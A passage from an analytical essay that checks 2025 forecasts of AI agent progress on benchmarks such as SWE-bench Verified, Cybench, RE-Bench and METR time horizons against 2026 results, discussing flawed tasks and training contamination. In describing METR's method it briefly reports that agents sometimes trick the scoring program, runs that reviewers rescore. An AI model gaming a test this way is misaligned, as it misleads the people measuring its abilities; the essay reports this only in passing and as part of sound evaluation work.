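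Google also left out two tasks that need internet access, one on fine-tuning a small language model and one on building a scaffold for programming contests. On three of the remaining five, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the company's earlier Gemini 2.5 models, and on the other two it scored roughly twice as high. Much of the recorded 1.13 therefore comes from those two tasks. Such an uneven gain is hard to predict with any smooth curve, and the survey's respondents presumably didn't foresee it either. They had the easier job here, because they could read the rules and allow for repeated attempts.

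### The plain-scaffold forecast was far too low

Checking the 54% forecast requires a result from a similarly plain scaffold, and the SWE-bench maintainers produced one in February 2026. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that they ran current models through the same small agent with the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, and the top ten all scored at least 70%. Opus 4.5 was already available in 2025, so its score is a fair test of a forecast for January 2026 even though the run came a few weeks later.

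The set-ups differ in ways that could affect the scores. The SWE-bench developers say their agent, mini-SWE-agent, has only a command line and a simple loop. It is simpler than the scaffold with three tools, but the 50-message limit may have cut off agents that needed longer. Most of the leading entries also ran with "high reasoning" settings, which let a model use more computing time to reason before it acts.

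Even "simple" scaffolds can improve. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it re-tested scored significantly higher. In earlier comparisons, changing the scaffold could move a recent model's score by up to 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from the 76.8% would leave about 62%, still well above the forecast, so the set-up could explain much of the error but probably not all of it.

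Pimpale and colleagues forecast that an ordinary, untuned agent would score 54%, a rise of 21 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of about 33%. The actual rise was 44 points, a gain ratio of 2.1, so their forecast underestimated progress more than the survey's did on Cybench. Anyone who had used 54% as a cautious planning figure would have been 23 points too low.

The gap between plain and tuned agents was also much smaller than the 33 points forecast for January 2026. The two recorded scores were only about 4 points apart. The extra work that developers put into scaffolds in 2024 had apparently become much less valuable by the end of 2025, at least on this test.

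### Dates, and a lucky jump

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would pass certain scores. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 10,000 random samples from their data, with some models repeated and others left out, and refitting the curves to each sample. The spread of the resulting dates gave a 95% interval.

| Milestone | Forecast | 95% interval | What happened |
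|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 93.9% on 7 April 2026 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | January 2028 | n/a | 97.0% by 1 September 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | probably February 2026 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench, low elicitation | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | 1.13 on five tasks, November 2025 |

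The forecast in the first row looks excellent, because it was made more than a year ahead and was apparently only a few weeks early. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes the model's SWE-bench Verified score as 93.9%, apparently the first above 90%. The median forecast from 15 people on Metaculus was 7 January 2026, which was three months early.

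But scores rose in a sudden jump rather than along the curve. The record was 80.9% at the end of December, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February. At the start of March, agents were about nine points below the curve, and then Mythos Preview passed it with 93.9%. The commenter, who had doubted that such a score was possible, called this "a huge discontinuous jump". If Anthropic had delayed the announcement until autumn and no rival had reached a similar score, the forecast would have looked half a year too early. Another commenter noted that Mythos Preview had only "sort of" come out that day, and a stricter definition of release would make the forecast look a little worse.

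A model might also score this high because it had seen the answers in training. *SWE-bench*, a summary of the system card, reports that Anthropic analysed this possibility at length and concluded that such contamination doesn't explain the improvement. The score was averaged over five trials at the model's maximum reasoning effort, so a single lucky run can't explain it either.

For plain scaffolds, the error is large however it is measured. The *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026) from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent on 1 September 2026. The forecast of 90% in January 2028 was therefore at least 16 months too late. Vals AI reports that each task cost $1.29 and used 1.09 million tokens on average. Although mini-SWE-agent is a plain scaffold, attempts of that length use far more resources than the agents on which the forecast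 was based.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 solved every task in a 35-task subset of Cybench, averaged over 30 single attempts at each. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes the company as saying that the model had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations". Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, about two months before the forecast's 95% interval began. Whether the model reached 90% on the full benchmark is slightly uncertain, because 35 of the 40 tasks is only 87.5%. It needed to solve only one of the other five, which seems likely, but the subset result can't confirm it.

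Going by the recorded score, the RE-Bench milestone was reached about 13 months earlier than forecast. The date fell inside the forecast interval, but that interval spans nearly eight years, so the date was likely to fall within it.

The Cybench interval was too narrow, partly because it came from bootstrapping, which measures how much a forecast depends on which models happened to be in the data. All 10,000 fits assume that the straight line and the S-curve continue, so the interval leaves out the chance that either stops fitting the data. That was probably the larger risk for forecasts about a field that was changing its training methods.

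### Did the missing reasoning models make the forecasts too low?

The forecasters had recognised this risk. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation where three of the four worked, notes that the approach ignored recent advances in inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. Some of the four therefore considered the estimates too conservative. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved through larger training runs. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, appeared in only one high-elicitation entry.

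The warning implied that the forecasts would be too low, and three of the four for January 2026 were. The exception was the high-elicitation SWE-bench Verified forecast, which was based on the series that contained the o1 entry. This fits the warning rather well. Strong scaffolds had been making models plan, test their work and retry, and reasoning models learned to do more of this unprompted. That would let plain agents catch up with tuned ones, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, and the plain-scaffold forecasts would underestimate scores the most. The high-elicitation Cybench forecast was also too low, but that doesn't contradict this explanation, since hardly anyone had tuned agents for that test.

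I think this is reasonable support for the warning but a weak test of the cause. There are only four forecasts, and the same few models produced most of the results. An S-curve can also overshoot near the top of a scale for reasons unrelated to reasoning models. And companies had begun to train models directly on long tasks with tools, which would raise agent scores even without extra computation at the time of use.

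Checking the two steps separately would help show where the forecast went wrong. The first step failed if Elo ratings rose faster than the straight line, and the second failed if ratings followed the line but agents scored higher than their ratings implied. Pimpale and colleagues list o1 at 1335, and Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* gives Gemini 3 Pro a rating of 1501 in November 2025. If the two ratings were directly comparable, that 166-point lead would mean the newer model should win about 72% of comparisons. But a rating depends on which other models are in the pool and how the site calculates it, and both can change within a year. The two ratings are therefore not comparable enough to show which step failed.

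A more basic reason to suspect the second step is that Chatbot Arena records which answers people like in conversation, and a company can make a model much better at fixing code or breaking into a server without making its chat answers more popular. *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting*, a research proposal, similarly argues that Elo ratings and standard benchmarks may capture too little of how agents behave. The link between Elo and agent scores held well enough while companies trained models mainly to chat and answer questions, but it was likely to change once they started training agents.

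### Replacing Elo with a better index

One obvious improvement is to replace chat ratings with a number based on benchmark results. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025, after work with researchers from Google DeepMind. According to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, the index combines at least four scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks, and predicts benchmark performance well.

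The index comes from an item response model, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each language model gets a single ability, each benchmark gets a difficulty, and the expected score rises along an S-curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. This is close to the second step above, except that the abilities and difficulties are estimated together, so a coding or hacking score can directly raise a model's rating, which it couldn't do on Chatbot Arena.

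*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, applies the same idea to agents. It records two observations from each run, namely which parts of the task the agent did better than a human reference solution and how far its final score was above or below the reference. The second observation lets a near miss count for more than an attempt that falls far short. The fit puts agents and tasks on one scale, where ten points equal one unit of log-odds. A task's difficulty is the strength at which an agent passes it half the time. On a standard logistic curve, an agent ten points stronger would pass about 73% of the time, and one twenty points stronger about 88%.

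A scale like this would suit forecasting, because a forecast rise in agents' strength would translate directly into expected scores. It would also show where the forecast is unreliable. In *FrontierCS 2*, the strongest agent can manage a task of median difficulty about half the time, and the difficulty of each task is too uncertain to rank them individually. So even a correct forecast of an agent's strength could give a noticeably wrong score on a small set of tasks.

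*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* instead uses small, automatically generated tests of skills that long tasks require, such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability, to predict agents' SWE-bench scores. In preliminary results, some of these tests were unusually good predictors. They could give developers a cheap way to estimate how a new model will do on an expensive benchmark.

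These methods mostly address an easier problem than the one Pimpale and colleagues took on. Predicting one score for an existing model from its other scores requires only the second step. Predicting next year's best score also requires forecasting how capable next year's models will be. A better index doesn't provide that forecast, so someone still has to extrapolate the trend and judge whether the past pace will hold. Epoch AI's finding that its index predicts benchmark scores well is a good reason to prefer it to Elo for the second step, but it doesn't show that an index-based forecast made in February 2025 would have come closer to 82% on Cybench.

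## How did forecasts of agents' time horizons fare?

METR's time horizon measures an agent's strength in human working time, whereas chat ratings and capability indices use abstract units. Horizons grew almost twice as fast in 2025 as METR's long-run trend implied. Several forecasts for 2026 still underestimated this growth, while AI 2027's curves overestimated it.

### How METR estimates a horizon

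*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average and are asked to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so runs of one hour and four hours make it a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own trial runs. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

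Agents then attempt the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original measurements, and METR now makes six. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and rescore them. METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(a − b·log₂ t)

In this formula, t is the task's length in human minutes, and σ is the logistic function from the earlier S-curves. The constant a sets how far the curve extends toward longer tasks, and b is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. The expression in brackets equals 0 at the 50% horizon and ln 4, or about 1.39, at the 80% horizon.

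GPT-5, for example, first got a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. When the result came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The two lengths are about 2.45 doublings apart, so the fitted curve's slope, b, is 1.39/2.45, or 0.57. The curve gives GPT-5 a 36% chance on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon. That 36% is an average over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

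A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much sooner. It doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for two hours, because METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, and someone who knew the project would often be faster. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of testers is small and biased and that the tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as coordinating with others or facing consequences for mistakes. These objections matter more for the level of the horizon than for its growth. If METR overstated every human time by a factor of three, all horizons would be three times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the overstatement were larger for long tasks than for short ones.

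### The seven-month trend as a forecast

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. People soon used this historical trend to make forecasts. METR, too, extended it by six months when assessing the risks of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to put an upper limit on what OpenAI might have by then.

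Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon than the trend predicted. In a revised set of measurements called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February 2025, at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later. If horizons double every 207 days (just under seven months), its horizon should have been 60 × 2^(273/207), or about 150 minutes, but METR measured 320 minutes.

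On the long-run trend, agents would not have reached 320 minutes until July 2026, but they did so more than seven months earlier. Their time horizon doubled about every 113 days over those nine months. The four-month doubling time tentatively suggested in the paper for 2024 would have given a much closer forecast of about 280 minutes.

The same sum can be done for later models:

| Model | Released | Forecast, doubling every 207 days | Forecast, doubling every four months | METR's estimate |
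|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6.4 hours | 24 hours | about a work week |

The last two estimates are much rougher than the first. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, comes from a new set of tasks that METR introduced in November 2026, and the only sources for it here are press reports. Even so, if a work week is 40 hours, the seven-month trend is off by a factor of about six, and rough measurement is unlikely to explain an error that large.

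METR has also changed its figures for models it had already tested. On 3 March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Both numbers in the first test, 60 and 320 minutes, predate the correction. A 20% cut would put Opus 4.5's horizon at 256 minutes, still 70% above the forecast.

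The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 about a month earlier had changed some models' horizons more. The models were the same, but with new tasks in the suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A forecast that matched GPT-5's first result exactly would have been a third too low for the second, so any forecast of a horizon needs to specify the edition of the suite. The seven-month trend was too slow even on the old tasks, where Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

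In the original paper, METR compared an exponential curve with straight-line and hyperbolic ones, and the exponential fitted far better. Growth stayed close enough to exponential afterwards, but the forecast pace was wrong because it was an average since 2019, which gives a lot of weight to years when companies trained models differently. The choice of pace matters for METR's six-month risk assessments, because in six months the horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 on the slower trend and by 2.8 on the trend that doubles it every four months.

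### AI 2027's two curves

AI 2027 predicted *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the time horizon grows without limit by then. Such a curve looks much like an ordinary exponential in its first year, which makes it hard to test early.

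The team also published a graph of the 80% horizon that contained an error, so the AI Futures Project compared the actual 80% horizon with two curves when it graded the scenario. The horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, and at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the April 2025 model. The central curve was taken from the runs in which an AI matches the best human coders in March 2027.

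In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post, who could see only the published curve, read it as showing a 4-hour horizon at the end of 2025 and doubted that any model would reach that from GPT-5's 25 minutes. On 8 May 2026, METR's longest 80% horizon was still only 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview.

The authors reasonably grade both the curve their model produced, which scored 1.04, and the one they drew by mistake, which scored 0.66. But nobody outside the team could have relied on the corrected curve at the time, so its score is evidence about the model rather than about the forecast that people read. The authors add that the newer model they now use would have scored between the two.

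The forecast's good grade probably no longer held by the end of 2026. Its central curve reaches about three work weeks (120 hours) at 80% reliability by then. To get there from the May figure, agents' time horizons would have had to double more than five times in under eight months, or once every 45 days. The November estimate for the best models was about one work week. That is only a third of what the central curve requires about six weeks later, even if the estimate is an 80% horizon. If it is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the shortfall is several times larger. A trajectory for the same scenario from the newer model is even further off, since it reaches about a year by the end of 2026.

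Naam's comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is harsher. Using data that Google and OpenAI released about their own staff's work, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible assignments. He estimates that the original AI 2027 curve overstates the time horizon for such work by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October, by his estimate, than the curve or METR's trend would predict.

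This verdict on the forecast is somewhat unfair, because the curve was about tasks like METR's, and Naam himself credits its authors with warning that real work could be very different. He also notes that a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would account for part of the gap. His evidence on the growth rate is more troubling. A constant gap between test tasks and real ones would only delay the scenario by a few doublings, but if the gap is widening, even a perfect forecast of METR's number would be little help in predicting how soon AI can do research.

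### Did forecasters correct for 2025?

By January 2026 it was clear that horizons had been doubling in less than four months. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts for 2025 had ranked third in AI Digest's survey, published new ones that month on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be too long for METR to measure precisely, probably above about 40 hours.

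She later explained that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised her forecast to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. Growth from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours implies a doubling time of almost six months. If she had assumed that the pace of 2025 would continue, she would have forecast about 57 hours. Measured in doublings, she raised the long-run figure by less than a quarter of the amount that the 2025 pace implied.

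Caution was reasonable, because nearly all her benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been too high, and some people she respected told her that the new ones were somewhat too bullish as well. A year of fast growth could also have been a temporary surge. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early in the year, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and that they couldn't keep doing so once the share was large.

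Cotra withdrew her forecast within about seven weeks. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so horizons had to double only once more in almost eleven months to reach her median of 24 hours. In a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

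METR published its next major results on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is still about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not happened, though the period covered by the forum post's forecast does not end for another year.

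If a work week means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was about 0.7 doublings too low, and the result fell near the top of her range. Her revised guess may turn out slightly high. At the reported pace, horizons would grow from 40 hours at Astra's release in early September to about 85 hours by the end of December, and METR would need to have tested a model that good by then. Both of her forecasts were much closer than the seven-month trend. In August she also reviewed ten less formal predictions, about topics such as video games and mathematics, and concluded on Planned Obsolescence that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected.

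In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave median forecasts of about 3.4 hours for the 80% horizon. On 8 May METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, within 10% of that. At a doubling time of four months, agents would close the gap in roughly 16 days. Naam puts the same model at 4 hours, which is already above the panel's medians. The panel was therefore forecasting hardly any progress beyond the very short term. Some members may not have known how good the newest models were when they answered, since METR published the Mythos result after a delay.

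Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, underestimated agents on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he writes that he had expected their 50% horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thinks it is around 20 times as long, and that a factor well above 100 is plausible. On such tasks an agent can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project. In his own trials, agents did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on large software projects, though the code quality was poor and the agents needed some reminders to keep going.

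Greenblatt had also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expects it to be faster. He forecasts that by the end of 2026, agents will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these easily checked tasks, but only hours or days at 90% reliability. Nobody has a standard set of year-long tasks with measured human times, so it may never be possible to check his forecast precisely.

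### Why scores above 16 hours can't settle the forecasts

METR can locate an agent's 50% horizon only if it has tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, which left little to set an upper limit on the estimate (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The suite contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The human times for the longest tasks are also more often guesses than measurements.

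The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is about equal to the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the data were compatible with no progress since November, while the upper end would have been a twelvefold improvement. Cotra's whole range, from 15 hours at her 20th percentile to 40 hours at her 80th, fits inside that interval, so the result could not show which part of her range was most accurate. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

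When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it reported the model's horizon as at least 16 hours and noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The result showed that Cotra's lower figure of 15 hours was too low, but METR could not tell whether the horizon was 20 hours or 60.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the same tasks still leave plenty of headroom at 80% reliability. He's right, which is why the panel's 3.4 hours is a better forecast to check than Cotra's 24. An 80% horizon of about three hours falls among tasks of ordinary length for the suite, many of which have measured human times. The drawback is that an 80% horizon leaves out longer tasks that an agent completes only half the time. An agent that fails half of its day-long tasks can still be very useful to someone who can check its work easily.

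Longer tasks only partly solve the problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November suite added far longer tasks and more open-ended work. These additions make an estimate of 40 hours possible, but they also change what the estimate measures. Cotra foresaw this in January but decided not to think too hard about it. If Greenblatt is right about the factor of 20, a suite with more easily checked projects could give the same agent a much longer horizon, and the difference could exceed the error in any of these forecasts.

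Cotra also questions whether very long horizons mean anything. One person has to debug a failing test from beginning to end, but a month-long project can be split among several people, and a project of several years almost always is. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size by dividing it up. Its horizon would then rise sharply without a matching increase in skill. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way would fully work, because planning a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs the overall picture might take two months.

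Some of METR's new tasks have no simple right answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent can therefore have a time horizon of a work week on checkable software tasks and still fail at choosing what to test, which is part of METR researchers' work.

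## Why did forecasters expect too much on SWE-bench Verified?

The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the highest score by then was 80.9%. Agents apparently passed 88% in April 2026, about three months later than forecast. Two things probably explain most of the delay. First, many respondents knew o3's announced score of 71.7%, which no released model matched until May 2025. Second, the test had far more flawed tasks than anyone realised, so agents had less room to improve than there appeared to be.

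### Why 90% looked reasonable

Epoch AI read respondents' explanations for their forecasts and found that some argued coding tasks suit reasoning models particularly well. They had good reason to think so. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. The full o1 gained another 8.6 points, and an early version of o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1.

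Others pointed out that AI companies work hard on this particular test. Anthropic often puts it first when it announces a model, and Epoch AI says that some people's job is to raise the score. Still others expected scores to follow the usual S-curve. With o3 at about 72%, they thought scores were on the steep part and would soon level off near 90%, which they took to be the practical maximum.

Epoch AI thinks all these arguments are broadly right and finds it "slightly puzzling" that scores didn't end up closer to 90%. The AI Futures Project, which had also expected too much, calls progress on the test "surprisingly slow". But the arguments about reasoning models and company effort imply only that scores will rise quickly, not how high. The S-curve argument depends on where scores stop rising, and in January 2025 nobody had a good estimate of how many tasks an agent could pass.

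### Was o3's 71.7% a fair starting score?

Binksmith and colleagues excluded o3's score of 71.7% because they considered it a best-of-five result (pass@5). If they were right, respondents who started from that score were using an inflated number, which could explain why their forecasts were too high.

OpenAI's own description is ambiguous. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that every model got "5 tries to generate a candidate patch", that a task counted as failed if the model failed after five attempts, and that OpenAI averaged the results over three trials. This could describe a best-of-five score, or it could mean that the model had five chances to produce any patch.

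OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* supports the second reading. It describes the same five tries in more detail, for models run with a scaffold called Agentless. OpenAI discarded tries that produced an empty patch and averaged the success rate of the rest. If a model returned three empty patches, one correct patch and one wrong one, this method would give it 50% for that task, while pass@5 would give it 100% and a strict average over all five tries would give it 20%. The method is therefore a slightly generous form of pass@1. The system card doesn't mention the early o3, so some doubt remains, but it says that OpenAI used this method for every model except one version of o3-mini.

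The finished model's scores also suggest that the early version's 71.7% was close to a single-attempt score. In the system card for o3, OpenAI reports 71% for a version without safety training, averaged over four tries per task. A later OpenAI document lists 69.1% for o3. If the early version had needed five attempts to reach 71.7%, its single-attempt score should have been well below that, and the finished model would have had to improve a lot to score about 70%. That is possible, since OpenAI had changed both the model and the scaffold, but a single-attempt score of about 71.7% is a simpler explanation.

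OpenAI left out 23 tasks. Counting them as failures would lower the 71.7% score to 68.4%, still well above any other result available when the survey closed. The best rival claim that week was 64.6%, reported by the chief technology officer of the software company Weights & Biases for an agent built on o1.

The higher starting scores make the forecast look worse:

| Starting score | Where it comes from | Gain ratio |
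|---|---|---|
| 55.0% | AI Digest's original figure | 0.78 |
| 64.6% | Weights & Biases, January 2025 | 0.70 |
| 69.1% | o3 as later released | 0.62 |
| 71.7% | o3 as announced in December 2024 | 0.56 |

Scores rose about 9 points from 71.7%, but forecasters had expected a rise of 16. They therefore can't blame their error on the number of attempts. If o3's score was effectively pass@1, the AI Futures Project's low grade for its own forecast, which apparently starts from that score, is also fairer than it first appears.

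The date of the o3 score is a better explanation. OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025, and the first released model to beat 71.7% was Claude Sonnet 4 in May, with 72.7%. Respondents who added a year's progress to 71.7% were therefore counting from a date five months too early. Released models rose from 72.7% to above 88% in less than eleven months, so these respondents were roughly right about how long the rise would take.

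### How many tasks could an agent pass?

In early 2026 Epoch AI doubted that flawed tasks had held scores down, because an error rate of 5 to 10% would still allow scores of 90% or more. In Epoch AI's own runs, at least one model had solved 87% of the tasks.

A month or so later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a much higher error rate. OpenAI had run o3 on the test 64 times and picked 138 tasks that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked any problems they found. They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be so flawed that solving them would be extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person.

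In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests require a detail that the task description doesn't specify. One task is to add support for type hints to a diagram tool, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that writes a correct solution but gives the function another name fails. In 26 others, the tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. For instance, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven have other faults.

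The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full set. If an agent can't pass any of them, its highest possible score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the 500 tasks. Those could contain more errors, but o3 solved them consistently, so few of them can be impossible.

The audit shows that scores had little room to rise above o3's level. The 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently are 72.4% of the test. To score 88%, an agent has to pass 440 tasks, or 78 more. Only 56 of the other 138 were sound, so even an agent that solved every sound task would have needed to pass 22 flawed ones. The respondents could not have known this, because OpenAI published the audit more than a year after the survey closed.

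Flawed tasks also slow progress before agents reach the maximum, which Epoch AI's argument overlooks. A rise from 55% to 88% multiplies the odds of success by six. If the practical maximum is 90%, the starting score is equivalent to 61% of what is achievable. Multiplying those odds by six gives 90% of what is achievable, or a score of about 81%. The table applies the same calculation to other maximum scores and to the rise that forecasters expected from o3's 71.7%:

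| Practical maximum | Forecast if the start is 55% | Forecast if the start is 71.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 95% | 84.7% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| 83.6% | 76.9% | 79.1% |

An error rate of 10%, the top of Epoch AI's range, is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the shortfall. If scores could not exceed 83.6%, agents would have improved faster than forecast. The calculation applies best to respondents who extended a curve towards 100%. It applies less to those who had already assumed a maximum of about 90%, because they expected agents to nearly reach that maximum within a year.

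OpenAI was arguing for a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, so it wasn't a neutral judge. However, it had also created SWE-bench Verified, so it was criticizing its own earlier work in the audit. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". The two error estimates may differ partly because OpenAI's engineers seem to have counted many tests that were unfair but not impossible to pass.

### Did later models remember the answers?

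Models soon exceeded the 83.6% limit. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September. Even if both models solved all 418 sound tasks, Mythos Preview must have passed about 52 of the 82 flawed ones, and Opus 5 about 67.

A skilled agent could solve some of these honestly. It might examine the whole mathematical function and fix all three bugs, although the description mentions only one. But even if an agent solved every sound task, all 26 tasks with tests for extra behaviour, and the seven with other faults, it would score only 90.2%. To reach 97.0%, it would also have to pass 34 of the 49 tasks whose tests require an unstated detail. A project's naming habits make some of these details easy to guess, but probably not 34 of them.

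Models may have learned the details in training, because the projects behind the test and the original fixes are all public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly mention. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A developer who followed Django closely might have known that too, so this isn't quite the same as memorising the answer.

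OpenAI found clearer cases by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced exact details of some fixes, and Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. These examples show that all three had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models remembered the tasks. They gave models a task's number and small parts of its description, without any code, and had experts judge whether the replies contained information about the fix that the prompt hadn't supplied. Every model gave such information on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled actual code from the fix or details of the tests. Some of the 65% may be good guesses, because naming the right file also counted. *Cross-Context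 Verification* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time for code from elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues also disguised the code. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions and rewrote parts of the code without changing what it did. The models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them the most. On newer tasks, written after the models came out, the same disguises didn't lower the scores. This is good evidence that scores fell because the code was no longer familiar, not because it was harder to work with. The study covered four models, most of them small and cheap, so it doesn't show how much Mythos Preview or Opus 5 relied on memory.

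Anthropic has denied that memorised answers explain Mythos Preview's improvement. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it checked for signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Verified and two related tests, and left the tasks that showed them out of its headline scores.

Exposure to the answers probably helped the 2026 models pass some of the flawed tasks. It explains the size of the jump from 80.9% to 93.9% less well, because earlier models had also seen some of the answers. Exposure raises scores, so it can't explain why they fell short of the forecast in 2025. If the best agent of 2025 had depended on familiar code as much as the models that Chen and colleagues tested, its score on disguised tasks would have been between 66% and 75%, even further below the forecast.

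### Were the remaining tasks simply too hard?

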